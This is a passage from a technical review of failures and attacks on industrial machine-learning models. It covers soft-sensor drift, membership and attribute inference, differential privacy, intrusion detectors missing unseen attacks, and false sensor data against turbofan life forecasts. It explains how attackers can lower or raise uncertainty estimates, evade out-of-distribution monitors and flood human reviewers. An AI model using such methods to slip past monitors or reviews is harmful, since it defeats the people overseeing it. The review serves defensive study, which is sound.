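If nearly all recent signals are healthy, the network can overfit to the healthy class and become worse at recognising faults. Liu and colleagues designed their checks partly to prevent this, and report higher accuracy than competing methods.

Higher accuracy does not make the probabilities reliable. A network trained before the change produces all the new labels, and cross-entropy training raises confidence in a label whether it is right or wrong. Checking calibration still requires some true labels from the new conditions. Uncertainty scores can only partly replace them, since even the best ensemble in Jalayer and colleagues' tests missed many slightly noisy signals.

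### Reports from plants

Engineers have long known that soft sensors deteriorate in use. Zhai and Shardt attribute this to a growing mismatch between the plant and the model, and warn of financial losses and safety risks. But detailed public accounts of failures in deployed models are harder to find than benchmark results, perhaps because companies have little reason to publish such accounts.

In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on January data from a 660 MW thermal power plant. The networks estimated the pressure drop of flue gas across an air preheater from eight temperature and oxygen readings, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 in testing. The researchers then ran them on other recorded data from January and April, and declared a failure once the average daily error exceeded twice the test error three times in a row. The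 networks did well in January but failed between 7 and 10 April.

The cause is uncertain. Both the inputs and the correlations between variables had changed by April, which suggests a mixture of covariate and conditional shift. The interval between measurements had also changed, from ten minutes to eight. The researchers replayed recorded data, so the case does not show how operators would have responded to the wrong estimates.

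Retraining on recent data restored much of the accuracy. With five-day batches of data, adjusting only the network's last layer gave a typical error of 0.040, close to the original test error of 0.038. Adjusting all layers gave 0.067, and an ensemble gave 0.056. Ashraf and colleagues recommend the ensemble for five-day batches, even though adjusting only the last layer gave a lower error. With eight-day batches, adjusting all layers gave the lowest error, 0.038. This plant could retrain quickly because it measures the pressure drop directly, whereas most soft sensors estimate a quantity for which labels are scarce.

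Two other studies use real plant data but focus on maintaining soft sensors. Lu and Chiang (2018), in *Semi-supervised online soft sensor maintenance experiences in the chemical industry*, monitor two indicators for signs of extrapolation or declining accuracy. When the indicators show that the model needs updating, Lu and Chiang update the means and variances of the inputs and output but leave the learned relation unchanged. This can correct for a change in the usual level of a measurement, but if the relation itself changed, the model would need to be refitted. Cao, Gopaluni and Cao (2022), in *Soft Sensor Change Point Detection and Root Cause Analysis*, use six months of data from a cracking unit at a Canadian refinery to detect when a soft sensor's behaviour changes and to trace the cause.

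The networks in the power plant case produced single values without intervals, so the case cannot show whether uncertainty estimates would have risen before the errors crossed the threshold.

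## What attackers gain from an overfitted model

An overfitted model performs better on its training records than on new ones, and an outsider who can query it may use that difference to work out which records were used to train it. Overfitting can also help an attacker avoid detection, because a detector that has learned the details of known attacks may miss a new one.

### How membership inference works

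To carry out membership inference, the attacker needs a copy of the record in question and a way to query the model. Suppose a gearbox classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 99.9% for one signal and 70% for another. The losses are 0.001 and 0.36, so the first signal is more likely to have come from the training data.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analyses such attacks as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a training record or a new record from the same distribution, and the attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is the share of training records labelled "training" minus the share of new records wrongly labelled "training". It is 0 for random guessing and close to 1 for perfect detection.

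The simplest attack assumes only that the loss never exceeds some bound $B$. If the loss on a record is $L$, the attacker answers "new" with probability $L/B$. On average, the attacker then gives that answer for a share $R(f)/B$ of new records and $R_{\text{emp}}(f)/B$ of training records. The advantage is the difference between the two, averaged over possible training sets:

$$\text{Advantage} = \frac{R(f) - R_{\text{emp}}(f)}{B}$$

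The attacker's advantage is the generalisation gap divided by $B$, the bound on the loss. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $B = 1$. If accuracy is 100% on training data and 80% on new data, the attacker answers "training" for all the training records and 80% of the new ones, an advantage of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Hiding the model's probabilities would not stop this attack, because it uses only the predicted label.

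An attacker with an advantage of 0.2 wins the coin-toss game 60% of the time, but the same attack is much less useful for searching a large collection. If 10 of 1,000 candidate records come from the training data, the attack can label all 10 as training records but also wrongly label 792 of the other 990. Researchers therefore often report how many training records an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate.

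Vieira and colleagues' tuned Paderborn networks averaged 55% to 80% accuracy on new bearings. The same attack would have an advantage of roughly 0.2 to 0.45 in distinguishing these networks' training bearings from new ones. It would be much worse at identifying which individual recordings were used in training, because a network that recognises a bearing also does well on new recordings of it.

For forecasts of remaining useful life (RUL), the attacker can compare the size of the error with a threshold. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ on training records and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ on new ones, the best threshold is

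$$t = \sigma_{\text{new}}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln r}{r^2-1}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}$$

If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 cycles on training data and 10 cycles on new data, the threshold is 6.8 cycles. About 82.6% of training errors fall below it, compared with 50.3% of new ones, so the attacker's advantage is 0.32. An attacker who knows only the training figure of 5 cycles, perhaps from a product brochure, could use it as the threshold and still have an advantage of 0.30.

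### What a plant could lose

Membership inference reveals only whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data, which limits the damage. A competitor with a stolen batch record might use it to check that the record is genuine. The data's owner might also use it. For example, a bearing supplier that lent failure records for one project could test whether the customer had trained a commercial product on them.

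Attackers can also use a model to fill in the missing parts of a record, which is called attribute inference. Suppose a soft sensor estimates product purity, and a competitor knows everything about one batch, including its true purity of 95%, except the catalyst dose. The model predicts purities of 93%, 95% and 97% for the three possible doses. If its typical error is 0.2 points on training batches and 2 points on new ones, the middle dose is almost certainly right for a training batch but only a reasonable guess for a new one.

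Yeom and colleagues show that this extra risk to training records depends both on overfitting and on how strongly the hidden quantity affects the output. If changing the dose moved the estimate by 20 points, the attacker could infer the dose for any batch, whether or not the model was trained on it. Overfitting would then add almost nothing to the attacker's ability to recover the recipe.

A model can also reveal properties of the whole training set. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose shared model reveals its loan default rate. The industrial equivalent might be a scrap rate or the share of machines with a certain fault. Preventing overfitting does not solve this problem. A calibrated fault classifier has to reflect how common faults are, so its average output on typical machines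 estimates the fault rate.

The most serious outcome is that an attacker recovers complete training records. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a continuum from membership inference to reconstruction, and cites language and image-generating models that reproduce training examples. A fault classifier that returns three probabilities reveals far less per query, so results from generative models are weak evidence of how easily an outsider could reconstruct a vibration signal.

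### Attacks on data like a plant's

Public demonstrations of these attacks on a plant's own records are hard to find. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested a fairly close case using hourly electricity consumption from Portuguese households. They trained two kinds of network on 20 households to forecast the next 20 hours from the previous 100, and used early stopping to limit overfitting. They then tried to distinguish those households from 20 others.

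The attacks used 64 shadow models, which are copies that an attacker trains on known data to learn how outputs differ between training records and new ones. Against the more accurate network, the best attack identified 73% of the training households without a false positive, but it assumed that the attacker could train shadow models on data from the candidate households. When the researchers trained the shadow models only on data from other households, no attack identified more than 13%.

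Each run included only 20 households from outside the training data, so finding no false positives does not rule out a true rate above 10%. The results also varied widely between runs. Still, identifying a household was much easier than identifying a single stretch of its data, because the attacker could combine evidence from thousands of overlapping records. The best attack on single records found about 7% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

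The attacks worked better when there were fewer households, which is unfavourable for industry because plants often have data from only a handful of failed assets. The researchers also tested recordings of brain activity, and several attacks identified every training patient for one type of network. They attribute the attacks' greater success on these recordings partly to finer time resolution and to signals that are highly specific to each person. Vibration data share both traits, since sensors sample them rapidly and Vieira and colleagues' network learned to recognise individual bearings. A model trained on vibration may therefore be more exposed than one trained on hourly consumption, but nobody can infer the size of that risk from results on households and patients.

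These attacks also require less computation than they used to. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, replace hundreds of independent shadow models with a few that closely imitate the target. They report that this outperforms earlier leading attacks while using less than 5% of the computation.

### Whether preventing overfitting prevents exposure

Yeom and colleagues' formula shows that a large generalisation gap is enough for an attack to succeed. A model with a small gap may still be vulnerable, because the gap is an average and the danger may be concentrated in a few records.

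In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) looked for records whose presence in the training data could be inferred even when the model had not overfitted. Their method selects unusual records, trains reference models without them and tests whether the target model's output differs from the reference models' output. Among 20,000 images of handwritten digits, they found 16 that were vulnerable. The attack inferred that these images were present in 74% of the models, and 93% of those inferences were correct.

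Even a perfect attack on those 16 images would have added only 16/20,000, or 0.0008, to the average advantage. An engineer who checked only the generalisation gap would not have noticed these images.

The attack was much less successful on other data. For five vulnerable patients in a cancer dataset, it made confident inferences in only 3.2% of the models, with a precision of 89%. For 13 people in a census dataset, the figures were 5.2% and 74%.

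Long and colleagues attribute the exposure to the unique influence a record can have on a model. Suppose a plant has recorded one failure of a rare gear type. Its classifier might assign similar readings a 5% probability of failure if trained without that record, and 60% if trained with it. The record helps predict the next such failure, so a model that generalises well should learn from it. But the change in output also reveals that the failure happened. Records of rare failures are therefore likely to be both the most valuable in a plant's dataset and the most exposed.

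Regularisation reduced this exposure but did not remove it. With a penalty on squared weights, Long and colleagues could still infer the presence of one digit image in 34% of the models, with no false positives. They could detect one record in the census data only by querying the model about related records, so blocking queries about sensitive records would not be a complete defence.

In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) prove that the exposure of training records can grow even as a model's predictions improve. They study linear regression on normally distributed data with more parameters than training records, so the model fits every training answer exactly. An attacker who knew the true answers could identify training records by their zero error. The researchers therefore consider a harder case, where the attacker sees only the input and the prediction but knows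 how predictions for training and new records are distributed.

The model reproduces each training answer, noise included, so its predictions for training records vary as much as the answers do. Its predictions for new records vary less and less as it gains parameters. When the available features vastly outnumber those that the model uses, their formulas simplify to

$$\frac{\text{variance of predictions for new records}}{\text{variance of predictions for training records}} = \frac{1}{\gamma - 1}$$

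where $\gamma$ is the number of parameters per training record. At $\gamma = 2$, the variances are equal and the attacker's advantage is zero. At $\gamma = 5$, predictions for training records have twice the standard deviation of those for new ones, which gives an advantage of 0.32. At $\gamma = 10$, the advantage is 0.48, and it approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows. Meanwhile, the error on new records falls by 44% between $\gamma = 2$ and $\gamma = 10$. The training error is always zero, so the generalisation gap shrinks by the same proportion while the exposure grows.

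Ridge regularisation, which penalises squared weights, can make it easier for an attacker to tell a model's training records from new ones. It reduces the variation in predictions for both, but more for new records. Tan and colleagues prove this only for linear regression with many more parameters than records. They observed the effect of extra parameters in three more complex models, and they suspect, but do not show, that it extends to deep networks.

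Despite these results, regularisation and early stopping still help limit exposure, because a model with a large generalisation gap is vulnerable to even the crudest attack. A model described as "well-generalised" may still have a considerable gap. Johansson and colleagues report that early stopping prevented overfitting, but the more accurate network's relative error was 0.073 on training households and 0.102 on test households, about 40% higher. Some of the exposure they measured may therefore come from ordinary overfitting.

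Malicious training software can also expose which records a model was trained on. Yeom and colleagues prove that such software can hide this information in a model that generalises almost as well as one trained normally. Only someone with a secret key can read it. A plant that buys closed-source training software could not rule this out by testing the model's accuracy.

### Differential privacy and its cost

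Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let $A$ be a training algorithm that includes some randomness. The algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $Y$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(S') \in Y]$$

A common way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to the model's updates during training. If the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ is small, the model would probably have come out much the same without any given record, so an attacker can learn little about whether that record was in the training data.

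Yeom and colleagues prove that the advantage of any membership attack is then at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. This limit is 0.105 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but 1.72 for $\varepsilon = 1$, which is uninformative because the advantage can never exceed 1. The definition also holds with $S$ and $S'$ swapped, and using both directions gives a tighter limit of $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, or 0.46 for $\varepsilon = 1$. Unlike early stopping or regularisation, this protection covers every record, including unusual ones, and every attack on the model's outputs. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) explains that it can also limit attribute inference, because enough noise reduces the effect of a sensitive attribute on the output.

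Noise that hides a record also hides some of what the model should learn from it, which reduces accuracy, most of all when data are scarce. Suppose a plant wants to publish the average life of its gearboxes, which last between 0 and 100 weeks, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 100/(n\varepsilon)$ weeks, where $n$ is the number of gearboxes. This is 0.4 weeks for 700 gearboxes but 40 weeks for seven, which makes the result useless. Hiding one asset among seven is just as hard when training a network, although the method is more complicated.

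Engineers also have to decide what counts as a record. If each of an engine's 200 readings is a separate record with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee for the whole engine has $\varepsilon = 20$ and allows probabilities to differ by a factor of almost 500 million. To protect the engine, engineers must treat all its readings as one record, which leaves far fewer records to hide it among.

Researchers disagree about how much this loss of accuracy matters. Yeom and colleagues cite a private training algorithm that provably comes close to the best possible performance for certain well-behaved loss functions. Yang and colleagues, however, argue that noise-based methods lose too much accuracy for models that a company wants to sell. They instead retrain the model against a simulated attacker who adapts to each defence, and report better protection with less loss of accuracy. Their evidence covers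 only the attacks they tested, so the method does not offer differential privacy's guarantee against all others.

### Intrusion detectors that miss new attacks

An attacker who wants to disrupt a plant may care much more about its intrusion detector than its data. Many detectors learn from examples of normal traffic and attacks. Training rewards any rule that separates the two, even if the rule describes only the attacks in the dataset. If every recorded attack includes an impossible pressure reading, a detector can score perfectly by flagging only those readings. It will then treat a false but plausible reading as normal.

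Ordinary testing does not reveal this weakness, because a random split puts the same types of attack in the training and test data. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) therefore removed each type of attack from the training data in turn and measured how well detectors recognised it. They used 274,628 network packets from a gas pipeline testbed. About 22% of the packets belonged to attacks, which were of 35 types in seven categories, such as false sensor readings, malicious commands and network scans.

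The researchers tested three published detectors: a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network. A support vector machine separates classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them, and a recurrent network processes a sequence step by step. With every category in the training data, the random forest detected 97.8% of packets that maliciously changed process parameters. Without that category, it detected 2.2%. For commands that changed the state of devices, the recurrent network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 3.2% to 14.7% for the worst cases.)

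Some models still detected a category of attack that was missing from their training data. The random forest and the recurrent network detected almost 100% of packets with malicious function codes, which tell a device what operation to perform, while the support vector machine detected only 54.1%. Kus and colleagues attribute the high detection rates to an overlap with the network scans in the training data, some of which also used function codes that never occur in normal operation.

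In a second experiment, they trained each detector on only one type of attack. The detectors mostly recognised other attacks only if those attacks manipulated the same value or shared some other obvious trait. After training on false pressure readings within the normal range, the random forest could recognise many readings far outside it, but training on extreme readings did not help it recognise false readings within that range. Attacks that avoid obviously abnormal values are therefore harder to detect and may also be missing from the training data.

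The random forest was usually best at recognising attacks from its training data, but the support vector machine detected more of the unfamiliar attacks in the three categories with the largest drops. Kus and colleagues suggest that detectors that model known attacks very accurately tend to overfit them. By Kläs's criterion of application scope, missing a new attack is a failure to generalise if the supplier promised to detect unknown attacks. Otherwise, it is the result of a distribution shift. In either case, an attacker can choose a harmful shift, whereas a change in weather or load is harmful only by chance.

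The study covers one small testbed and three detectors. The researchers could not reproduce the results of four other publications well enough to include them. But newer work reports similar problems. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, tested detectors across two network datasets and found a significant generalisation gap. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that new industrial systems often lack labelled traffic, so operators reuse detectors from other systems, and these tend to generalise poorly.

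A high overall score can hide a detector's complete failure to catch unfamiliar attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a test on ordinary computer networks that withheld two families of attack from training. The detectors caught none of the 159 connections from those families, yet their weighted F1, a common overall score, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless. One detector still had an AUROC of 0.755, so it scored many attacks higher than normal traffic, but not high enough to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but caused more false alarms.

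Detectors trained only on normal operation avoid learning the signatures of known attacks, but Kus and colleagues cite evidence that they generally perform worse and raise more false alarms. Most of Shi and colleagues' detectors, for example, raised alarms far too often during normal operation.

Another option is to train on a wider range of attacks. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) altered inputs to generate artificial attack data for the SWaT water-treatment testbed. A detector trained with these samples reached 95% accuracy on real attack data absent from its training set. This is encouraging, but accuracy can include normal readings, so the figure is not directly comparable with Kus and colleagues' detection rates. The real attacks also came from the same testbed. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via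 a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) notes that many studies still test industrial detectors only on predefined faults or simple simulated attacks, but an adaptive attacker would not be limited to these.

### Whether sensitivity to small changes is overfitting

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed very slightly to make a classifier change its answer. A model can be just as sensitive to these changes without having memorised anything as an overfitted model, although one that has memorised accidental details should be easy to mislead by altering them.

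Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are fragile partly because they use every predictive feature available, including ones that an attacker can easily change. They slightly altered photographs so that a trained network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. A second network trained only on these photographs still classified unaltered ones far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class, even though people do not notice them.

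A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen in fault diagnosis. Suppose 400 independent features each average 0.1 for faulty machines and −0.1 for healthy ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible rule adds them up and diagnoses a fault if the total is positive. For a faulty machine, the total averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, so the accuracy is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. If an attacker lowers every feature by 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the average total falls to zero and the model detects only half the faults. More training data would not help, because the rule is already optimal for ordinary inputs.

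Overfitting can still make the attack easier. Suppose the model has also learned 1,600 irrelevant features, with weights of 0.25 or −0.25 that reflect only chance patterns in its training data. Accuracy on ordinary data falls slightly, to 96.3%. But the attacker can now shift the irrelevant features as well, and a change of just 0.05 per feature reduces fault detection to 50%. Without those features, the model would still detect 84% of faults after the same change. A clean test could therefore show only a slight loss of accuracy from overfitting even though vulnerability to deliberate changes has doubled.

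The usual defence, adversarial training, replaces training examples with versions altered to cause the largest error. This produces its own kind of overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that after a certain point, further training kept improving performance on altered training images but made it worse on altered test images. Stopping early avoided much of this decline and matched the gains of many methods that were more complex.

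Both groups experimented on photographs, and the size of the effect may differ for industrial signals. Engineers still face the same problem of choosing when to stop training. If they monitor only the error on unaltered validation data, they may continue training after the model's resistance to attack has begun to fall. They need to include altered inputs in the validation data, again from assets outside the training set.

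## Attacks on sensor data and on the uncertainty estimate

Small deliberate changes to the inputs can cause errors in a model that forecasts remaining useful life (RUL), just as they can in a classifier. Many RUL models return a single number, such as 52 cycles, and the maintenance schedule depends on it. An attacker who can alter the sensor readings may therefore be able to delay a repair or trigger an unnecessary one without altering the model.

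### False sensor data and a single forecast

Early evidence comes from *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019), which used C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated turbofan data. In the paper's scenario, an attacker attaches a device to an aircraft's data bus and alters readings from 3 of the engine's 21 sensors. The attack started at cycle 130, around when wear begins to show, and the false readings stayed within the limits on the sensors' data sheets.

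When an attack changed the sensor readings by random amounts until the engine failed, the root-mean-square error rose from 7.5 to 139 cycles for a convolutional network and from 5.4 to 44 cycles for a recurrent network. An attack lasting only 20 cycles raised the errors to 47 and 19 cycles, respectively, and one engine's forecast took more than 45 cycles to recover.

The false readings differed from the true ones by only 0.01% to 0.05%. But one of the three sensors measures a temperature near 642 degrees Rankine that varies by about 3 degrees across all the engines, so a 0.05% change is about a tenth of that range.

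A smaller error can be more dangerous than a larger one if it is harder to notice. For one engine, the recurrent network's forecast jumped to around 200 cycles while the true remaining life was falling below 100, so the engine would have looked healthy to an engineer. The convolutional network's forecast jumped even higher, above the engine's initial life, and Mode and colleagues expect someone to notice an error like that.

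Their results also show that choosing a model by accuracy alone can mean choosing one that is more vulnerable to attack. Without an attack, the most accurate recurrent network, which used 80 cycles of history, had an error of 5.4 cycles. One that used 70 cycles had an error of 6.9, but the attacks affected it least.

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, altered sensor data with changes calculated to increase the error instead of random ones. An attacker with full access to the model could raise the typical error of three networks by 194% to 234% with a single-step attack and by 394% to 451% with a multi-step attack.

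Keeping the model secret gave limited protection. Changes calculated on the convolutional network raised the recurrent network's error from 5.8 to 24.1 cycles, while an attacker with access to the recurrent network could raise it to about 31.5. Both networks had learned from the same data, which an outsider might not have. However, *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) reports that a substitute model trained on a different dataset could mislead the target more than one trained on the same data.

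Gungor and colleagues also tested a defence in which a detector judges whether the readings look altered. Normal-looking readings go to an ordinary model, and suspicious ones go to a model trained on altered examples. The models are separate because this adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on clean data. They report that, against attackers with full access to the forecasting model, the combination was up to 64.6% more robust than ordinary training and up to 52% more robust than adversarial training alone.

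In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) assumed an attacker who can change sensor readings by a limited amount but cannot alter the model, its calibration data or the alarm thresholds. On the simplest C-MAPSS subset, adding one fixed change to every engine's readings moved forecasts by 65 cycles on average and triggered orders for immediate maintenance in 70% of healthy cases. On a subset with six operating conditions, the same kind of attack raised the typical error only from 14.9 to 19.5 cycles and caused false alarms in 5% of healthy cases.

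The direction of the error also varied. Mode and colleagues' attack made a worn engine look healthy, but Arunkumar and colleagues' model was much easier to push towards predicting an earlier failure. On the simple subset, an attacker could lower the predicted remaining life by a median of 67 cycles but raise it by only 9. Their model was trained on remaining lives capped at 125 cycles, which may explain part of the difference. A plant cannot tell which error is harder to cause without testing its own model.

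### How an uncertainty estimate becomes a target

If a plant sends only uncertain forecasts to an engineer for review, an attacker has a reason to manipulate the uncertainty estimate. The attacker can lower the estimate on a wrong forecast so that nobody reviews it, or overload the reviewers by raising the estimate on sound forecasts.

The earlier ensemble of five networks shows how both attacks work. Its forecasts for one engine had a standard deviation of 10.9 cycles, including noise. A plant that reviews every forecast with a standard deviation above 8 cycles would review this one. But if false sensor readings moved the five forecasts to 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92 cycles, the standard deviation including noise would fall to 6.2, and the plant would accept a forecast of 90 cycles without review.

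For another engine, the networks' forecasts all fall between 50 and 54 cycles, and the plant would normally accept the result. False readings then spread the forecasts to 42, 45, 52, 59 and 62. The average is still a correct 52, but the standard deviation rises to 9.8, so an engineer has to review the forecast.

Making a model uncertain usually requires less knowledge of it, because almost any change that makes the readings unfamiliar is enough. Strong noise alone made Jalayer and colleagues' best ensemble flag most signals, and an attacker could add such noise without knowing anything about the model.

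### Ensembles, dropout and out-of-distribution detectors

Researchers first demonstrated these attacks on photographs. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made slight changes to images that left the classifier's accuracy the same but made it more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The attack worked on softmax probabilities, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Plant operators who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack.

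*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda et al., 2023) considers an attacker who wants to change a model's uncertainty estimate, whether or not the model's answer is correct. Attacks aimed only at the uncertainty estimate changed it more than attacks that also tried to cause wrong answers.

Detectors for out-of-distribution inputs have the same weakness. Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retested image detectors that had defences against altered inputs. Under a stronger attack, almost all of them did worse than random guessing. Earlier tests had used weak attacks or very small changes to the images.

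Adversarial training helps to some extent. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda and colleagues (2024) use theory and tests on publicly available image classifiers to argue that training a classifier to resist attacks that cause wrong answers also protects its uncertainty estimate against common attacks. This makes sense because a network whose probabilities barely move under small input changes leaves an attacker little room to raise or lower its confidence.

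Arunkumar and colleagues tested similar defences on turbofan forecasts. The table shows how often an attacker could cause a false alarm for a healthy engine. The adaptive attacker knows the defence's threshold and calculates a new change for each case.

| Defence | Clean cases sent for review | False alarms, fixed attack | False alarms, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | not tested |
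| Review if the ensemble disagrees | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training | not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |

The ensemble's disagreement barely hindered the adaptive attacker. The 92.5% is higher than the 70.2% without any defence because the fixed attack uses the same change for every case. The out-of-distribution detector looked perfect against the fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker evaded it in every case tested, with a median undetected error of 54 cycles. Testing a defence only against a fixed attack can therefore make it look far better than it is.

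Adversarial training raised the typical error without an attack only slightly, from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles. But it left almost half of healthy cases vulnerable to the adaptive attacker, so the encouraging results on photographs do not establish that the method protects forecasts.

An attacker can also overload maintenance planners with reviews. Arunkumar and colleagues' defence is a monitor that sends suspicious forecasts to a planner. It normally flags 2.7% of clean cases, but an attack designed to trigger it forced a review in 96.1% of cases. If each review takes half an hour, as they assume, the workload for 1,000 forecasts rises from about 14 hours to 480.

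Such a flood of reviews is easy to notice, and a review rate far above normal across the whole fleet is evidence of an attack. But the planner still has to find any real faults among the flagged cases, and if the plant switches off the monitor, the attacker can act unchecked. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting the number of reviews per machine but did not test this.

### Why altered inputs void the conformal guarantee

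Conformal prediction requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. An attacker who alters the new readings but not the calibration data breaks this requirement, and the new cases then tend to have larger errors than the calibration cases.

The interval can look normal even when the sensor readings are false. If false readings raise the earlier forecast of 52 ± 14 cycles by 30, the interval runs from 68 to 96. It is as wide as before but no longer contains the true life of 50 cycles.

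Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, gives an exact expression for the loss against the strongest possible attacker:

$$\text{lost coverage} = P(q - G < S \le q)$$

Here $S$ is the error (or other score) of the true answer on unaltered data, $q$ is the threshold, and $G$ is the maximum amount by which the attacker can raise that score. With $q = 14$ cycles and $G = 10$, the attacker can push every error between 4 and 14 cycles over the threshold. If 30% of cases have errors in that range, the attacker can reduce coverage from 90% to 60%.

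### Restoring coverage

One way to restore the guarantee is to limit $G$ and add that limit to the threshold. Randomised smoothing does this for an existing classifier by averaging its score over many noisy copies of the input. For a score $S$ between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is

$$\tilde{S}(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[S(x+\sigma Z,\,y)]\big)$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a position on the bell curve. If the attacker moves the input by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the smoothed score changes by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Gendler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, therefore calibrate with smoothed scores and raise the threshold by $\varepsilon/\sigma$.

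Suppose the threshold on the averaged score is 0.80, so a set contains every fault class with a probability of at least 20%. On the bell curve, a score of 0.80 corresponds to 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Adding $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$ raises this to 1.34, which corresponds to an averaged score of 0.91. The set now includes every class with a probability of at least 9%, so a signal with averaged probabilities of 74%, 16% and 10% gets three labels instead of one. More noise reduces the adjustment, but it can also hide the faint vibration of a small fault.

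The average is only an estimate, and computing it requires many runs of the network. Yan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the original guarantee ignored this sampling error. Once they accounted for it, the original method returned prediction sets too large to be useful on standard image datasets. Their improved versions made the sets considerably smaller.

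A Lipschitz-bounded network has a built-in limit on how fast its output can change. If the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs, a forecast's interval becomes

$$\hat{y} \pm (q + L\varepsilon)$$

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena et al., 2025) classifies images with networks that limit how much a change in the input can change the output. Each prediction requires running the network once, but engineers have to build and train the network with this limit, which may reduce its accuracy.

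The width depends heavily on how many readings an attacker can change. Suppose $L$ is 2 cycles per unit, $q$ is 14 cycles and the network uses the last 30 cycles of readings. An attacker who changes three sensors by up to 0.3 units alters 90 values, so the distance is at most $0.3\sqrt{90} \approx 2.8$, and the half-width grows from 14 to about 20 cycles. If the attacker controls all 14 sensors that vary in this dataset, the half-width grows to about 26 cycles.

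An ordinary network can be much more sensitive. Arunkumar and colleagues' intervals had a half-width of 28 cycles, and the fixed attack moved forecasts by an average of 65 cycles. A valid limit on that movement would therefore be at least 65 cycles, and adding it to the threshold would increase the half-width to at least 93 cycles on a scale of 125. The guarantee would hold, but the interval would be too wide to be useful for scheduling repairs.

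Engineers can calibrate on deliberately altered data instead of limiting every possible change. In Li's version, they add random changes of the kind they expect to each calibration case, then set the threshold as usual. If an attack makes the same kind of random changes, the altered calibration and test cases are exchangeable and the coverage guarantee holds again. If the attack differs, coverage can fall by up to the total variation distance between the calibration and test score distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Engineers usually cannot measure that distance before an attack.

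| Method | What engineers must know | Guarantee | Intervals or sets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The largest possible change | Average coverage against any change up to that size, allowing for sampling error | Often much larger | Many runs per prediction |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | The largest possible change | Average coverage against any change up to that size | Wider for stronger attacks and more sensitive networks | One run per prediction, but a specially built network |
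| Calibration on altered data | The attack's random pattern | Average coverage for that pattern only | Large if the changes confuse the model | Extra runs during calibration only |

Smoothing and Lipschitz limits suit a plant whose operators know how far an attacker could shift its sensor readings, for example because an independent check would catch any larger change. Calibration on altered data needs less computation, but its guarantee does not cover an attacker who deliberately chooses each change.

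### Conformal intrusion detection

Li's experiments show how much coverage an intrusion detector can lose. Li trained language models as detectors that assign network connections to one of five classes, such as normal traffic or denial of service. Each connection's features include packet counts, sizes and durations, and the sender controls some of them.

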